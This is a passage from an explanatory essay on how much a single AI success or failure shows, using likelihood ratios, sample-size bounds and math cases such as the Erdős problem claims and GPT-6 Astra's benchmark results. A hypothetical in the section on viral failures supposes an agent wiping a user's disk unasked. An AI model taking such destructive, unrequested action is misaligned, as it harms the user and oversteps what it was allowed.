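A weaker model's result can have more than one explanation, though. If the model doesn't improve, it may lack the ability or just be bad at following the prompt. If it improves a lot, the help may have supplied the answer or removed an obstacle that both models faced. Testing several weaker models, or looking for another way to get the same improvement, makes these explanations easier to tell apart.

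A case from November 2026 shows how useful that last check can be. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, and raised its score on 500 competition mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The change appeared to make the small model six times better at mathematics.

Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) gives a more mundane explanation, that the edit made Qwen less likely to get stuck repeating itself. Qwen had run out of tokens this way on 93% of the problems before the edit and on 33.1% after it. Astra also edited Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck like this, and its score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. This comparison alone would not rule out the possibility that Gemma was simply too weak to benefit.

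An independent rerun of the original Qwen was more informative. With its "thinking" mode off, which is the default, the same token limit and no changes to its weights, it scored between 44% and 52%. Qwen could already solve about as many of the problems as it did after Astra's edit, provided it didn't get stuck in a loop.

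## What one success or one failure is evidence for

An independent rerun of the original model helped confirm a mundane explanation for Qwen's sixfold gain in mathematics. Most people who see a striking result can't rerun anything, and have to decide from a screenshot or an announcement how much it should change their minds.

A single genuine counterexample disproves the claim that a system always succeeds at a task, or that it never does. But most arguments are about how often it succeeds, and one case barely narrows that down.

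### Likelihood ratios

A result is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first. Statisticians measure the strength of the evidence with the likelihood ratio:

probability of the result if hypothesis 1 is true / probability of the result if hypothesis 2 is true.

Suppose a good system gets 0.1% of easy questions wrong and a poor one gets 10% wrong. A tester who doesn't know which system she has chooses one easy question in advance, asks it, and gets a wrong answer. The likelihood ratio is 10% / 0.1%, so the failure favours "poor" by 100 to 1. She multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio. If she began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a good system, they are now 100 to 9 in favour of a poor one, or a probability of about 92%.

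A right answer would have given her much less evidence. The good system answers correctly 99.9% of the time and the poor system 90%, so the ratio is only 1.11 in favour of "good". It takes about 44 right answers to balance one wrong one. Ullman's advice to give failures more weight than average success rates makes sense here, because both systems usually succeed and the tester chose her question before seeing the answer.

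On very hard problems, by contrast, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. If a strong system solves 10% of some set of open problems and a weak one solves 0.1%, a success on a problem chosen in advance favours "strong" by 100 to 1, while a failure is only slight evidence for "weak".

### When someone picks the case afterwards

Now suppose that the public asks the system a million easy questions and someone posts a wrong answer that goes viral. A good system will have given about 1,000 wrong answers and a poor one about 100,000. Either way, somebody was practically certain to have one to post, so the viral failure favours neither hypothesis. The table shows how the evidence weakens as the number of questions grows.

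| Questions the failure was picked from | Chance of at least one failure, good system | Chance of at least one failure, poor system | Likelihood ratio in favour of "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| 10 | 1% | 65% | 65 |
| 100 | 9.5% | almost 100% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 |

A case's denominator is the number of attempts it was picked from, and the same screenshot can have different denominators for different people. A user who gets an absurd answer to one of her own ten questions has fairly strong evidence about the system. Strangers who see her post have much weaker evidence, because they would have seen someone else's post if hers hadn't existed.

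A viral failure can still be informative if a good system would hardly ever produce it. Suppose a good agent would wipe a user's disk unasked in one of every billion requests, and a poor agent in one of every 10,000. Over a million requests, the good agent has a 0.1% chance of doing it at least once, while the poor one is almost certain to. One confirmed case then favours "poor" by about 1,000 to 1. This argument needs a reason to think the failure is so rare in good systems. Its absurdity isn't enough, since the best models still make some absurd mistakes.

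Selection weakens successes as evidence in the same way. A system with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a system with a 50% chance on each attempt is practically certain to solve it. If researchers report only that a system succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, the result favours the better system by just 1.6 to 1, compared with 50 to 1 for a success on a single attempt.

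Companies can also choose which problems to report results on. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents "a selection of ten results", from which a reader can't work out a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of unsolved problems.

### What a small sample can show

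When the number of attempts is known, even a small sample puts limits on the success rate. Suppose a system succeeds on ten attempts out of ten. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is p^10, which is less than 5% if p is below about 0.74. An evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at least about 74%. If a system fails 20 times out of 20, solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 shows, with the same confidence, that its success rate is at most about 14%.

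| Number of attempts | If all succeed, the success rate is at least | If all fail, the success rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |

The first row describes the best kind of anecdote, a single attempt that someone planned in advance and would have reported either way. Even that rules out very little. At the other end, it takes 299 successes in a row to show a success rate of at least 99%. (These are one-sided limits. A calculator that allows for error in both directions will give about 69% for ten out of ten.)

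In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems 24 hours each, without human input, on ten research mathematics problems that mathematicians had already solved. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly. ProofCouncil, a harness built around the same model, answered nine, and a system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 answered none. By the same method, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on such problems is at least 39%, ProofCouncil's is at least 61% and the open-weight system's is at most 26%. The test therefore shows that GPT-6 Astra is better than the open-weight system on such problems, but ProofCouncil's two extra correct answers aren't enough to show that it is better than GPT-6 Astra alone. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra.

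All these limits assume independent attempts with the same chance of success. Repeated runs of one question support a limit only for that question. In Zhou and colleagues' programming test, the median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744. At that correlation, five runs of each of four problems provide about as much evidence about new problems as five independent attempts. If all 20 runs failed, the upper limit on the success rate for new problems would be about 45%, compared with 14% if the 20 attempts were independent.

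A shared fault can make the attempts even less independent. If an agent fails 20 times because its password has expired, the 20 failures provide no more evidence about its ability than one would.

### The open problems that weren't open

All these calculations also assume that the success was real. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Paul Erdős was a mathematician who posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote *FrontierMath Erdős*, runs a website that lists many of them as open or solved.

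Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems. "Open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder. Weil deleted the post.

The work was more modest than the post suggested. According to Scientific American, a mathematician named Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to search the literature when it produced a reference for one of the problems. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had gone to work for OpenAI, then used it to find existing solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11. Sellke wrote in his own post that the problems were "listed as open", but Weil described them as "previously unsolved".

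Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. This is too dismissive, because the person who runs the website hadn't known about those answers. AI tools later helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly through this kind of search. GPT-5 had succeeded at a useful task, but Weil's post described a different one. A system that could search the literature but not prove anything new would have produced the same ten references, so they weren't evidence that GPT-5 could do original mathematics.

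Others made the same mistake without a company's publicity. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof of Erdős problem 333 that he believed was the first of its kind. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had systematically tried AI on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. So at that time, if someone reported that AI had solved an open Erdős problem, a likely explanation was that the solution came from a forgotten paper.

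### What AI has proved since

The collapse of Weil's claim was no evidence that AI couldn't prove anything new, because GPT-5 hadn't tried and failed to prove those ten theorems. Withdrawing a false claim of success only removes that claim as evidence. Anyone who treated the episode as proof of a limit was shown to be wrong within three months.

In January 2026, Barreto and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728. Another AI tool checked the logic, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. The mathematician Terence Tao still urged caution about what such successes mean. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports him saying that many of the easier problems had never been seriously studied, so one could stay open for 50 years without anyone trying hard to solve it.

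That caution doesn't apply to the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946 and many mathematicians had worked on. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Fields medalist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended a human paper with the same result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

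In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found while working with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

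Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The case shows that a strong mathematician and Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis together, but not whether Claude could have done it alone or how often such a partnership would succeed on similarly hard problems.

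For several tests, we know how many problems the model was given. In the largest, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model and presented 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Three proofs were withdrawn within days.

| Test | Problems tried | Fully solved | Share |
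|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 (Quanta Magazine) | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 (Quanta Magazine) | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 (Leech and colleagues) | about 4,000 | about 234 | about 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra at First Proof | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The shares depend heavily on who chose the problems. First Proof used problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages, while Bloom picked the 68 for FrontierMath Erdős because they seemed the hardest and most interesting ones left.

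The count of successes also needs checking. The 353 "problems" in DeepMind's second test were formal statements, and some were parts or variants of the same problem. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements the system resolved came from seven problems, and it had unambiguously settled only four of those problems.

A score of zero also needs careful interpretation. Four other models attempted the 68 FrontierMath Erdős conjectures once each and solved none. A model with a 3% chance of solving each conjecture would still score zero about one time in eight, so the test can't show that any given one of the four is worse than GPT-6 Astra at such problems.

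### From one model to "AI"

Academic studies usually report the number of questions, so readers can calculate a success or failure rate. A more common weakness is that the summary contains a conclusion about AI in general, although the study tested only one model in one setup.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often this happens. They searched for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. A language model extracted the details from each paper, and two people independently coded a sample to check its output.

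For 12,668 of the papers, they could compare the best model tested with the best one available at the time. They used ECI, the index of combined benchmark scores that Naam used for time horizons. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best available. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

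The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. For the rest, the researchers assumed the test was run 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The typical paper lagged behind the best model under every assumption, but the gap may be much smaller than the headline figure.

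A lag is hard to avoid, since research takes time and the best models can be expensive. It misleads readers when the paper doesn't make clear what it tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about AI in general (confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%), and that the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. Of the 524 full texts that tested models capable of reasoning, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. Of the full texts that tested models capable of using tools, only 5.6% reported whether the model had tools. These omissions matter because a change of settings can move a score by tens of points, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed.

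The researchers found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions about AI used models further from the frontier than other papers did. They had expected such a gap, but the estimate was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that their audit doesn't show the papers' conclusions are wrong. They didn't rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many findings would change with a newer model, and some failures of old models persist in new ones. If a negative study used an old model, that is a good reason to ask for a new test, but not to dismiss the finding without one.

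### How to read an anecdote

A reader can work through a striking success or failure in the following order.

1. **Verify it.** Check that the result is real and that the system did the task in the claim, rather than an easier one with a similar description.
2. **Fix the configuration.** Establish the model version, prompt, reasoning budget, tools and human help.
3. **Ask for the denominator.** Find out how many attempts there were, on how many problems, and who chose which to report. If nobody knows, the case shows only that the result is possible.
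4. **Rerun it.** Repeat the test several times in fresh sessions with the same configuration. Leave the original result out of the count, since it's the reason for running the test.
5. **Vary it.** Change the wording and details, and include versions in which the correct answer is different.
6. **Compare with people.** Give suitable people the same task under conditions as similar as possible.
7. **Word the claim to fit.** State what the system did, under which conditions and how often.

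The easy steps come first because they often settle the matter. Weil's claim failed at the first step, and the reason was clear without rerunning GPT-5.

### A failure: "AI fails at clinical diagnosis"

Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study of GPT-4o mini that leads to this headline. The researchers give the model a bare prompt, with no reasoning option, tools or web search, and conclude in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. Suppose the researchers asked the model about each of 50 written cases once and marked 26 answers correct.

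To verify the result, a reader would check the 24 answers marked wrong, because a marker might have rejected correct diagnoses that used a different name for the disease. The headline leaves out the configuration, and if the paper doesn't give the model version, only the researchers can supply it. With 50 cases, the success rate on similar cases is between about 38% and 65%, assuming the researchers didn't choose the cases for being difficult.

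Rerunning the same cases would show whether the model always misses the same ones. A second test should use a current model with reasoning and search switched on, because the headline is about AI and GPT-4o mini is a small, old model. The tester could vary the cases by reordering the symptoms, or by changing one test result so that a different diagnosis becomes correct. Trying several models would also help, since in the car wash experiments a prompt that helped one model could fail with another.

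Doctors should then diagnose the same written cases from the text alone. If they got 28 right, the cases would be too difficult, or contain too little information, to justify the word "fails".

If only the original test exists, the headline should be that GPT-4o mini, with a plain prompt and no tools, correctly diagnosed about half of 50 written cases. That result would be useful to a clinic considering using the model in that way.

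### A success: Erdős problem 74

One of the two conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark concerns colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Erdős and two colleagues asked about infinite networks in which every finite part needs only two colours once a few links are deleted. They suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grew with the size of the part. GPT-6 Astra proved that if the number grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice.

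The verification is strong because a proof checker confirmed that the model had disproved exactly the statement in the benchmark. No solution was known when Bloom selected the problem in August 2026. The configuration is also public. A pre-release version of the model worked without human guidance or internet access, using Lean, other mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. It had up to 72 hours and an intended budget of $300.

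The benchmark score counts only successes within the $300 budget. OpenAI hadn't published its prices when the test ran, so the researchers calculated the model's costs at a rate that turned out to be too low and had to correct them afterwards. GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1, perhaps the oldest of Erdős's open problems, but the score leaves this out because the corrected cost was $405. The disproof is still evidence that the model can solve problem 1, but not that it can do so for $300.

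One attempt at each of 68 conjectures produced two successes. GPT-6 Astra then tried one of the solved conjectures, problem 74, five more times and succeeded every time. Leaving out the original success, these five results imply with 95% confidence that its success rate on this problem is at least 55%. The six disproofs appear to use three different arguments, which suggests that the model wasn't just repeating one lucky idea.

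These extra attempts also varied the budget and the setup, and the model still succeeded. Changing the problem made much more difference. The model solved two other conjectures in only one of three attempts each, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 86%. It solved none of another 56 conjectures in 172 completed attempts, but that is only about three attempts per conjecture, so it could still have a moderate chance of success on many of them.

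The benchmark run doesn't show how much faster or better GPT-6 Astra was than an expert starting from nothing, because nobody gave a group of mathematicians the same 15 hours that it took. Bloom did judge that a human solution to any of the 68 problems would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and most of the problems had received a lot of attention.

The evidence supports the claims that GPT-6 Astra can reliably disprove Erdős problem 74 on its own for less than $300, and that it settled two of 68 hard open problems on its first attempts. "GPT-6 Astra solves Erdős problems" would be too broad, because 63 of the 68 were still unsolved after more than $220,000 of computation.
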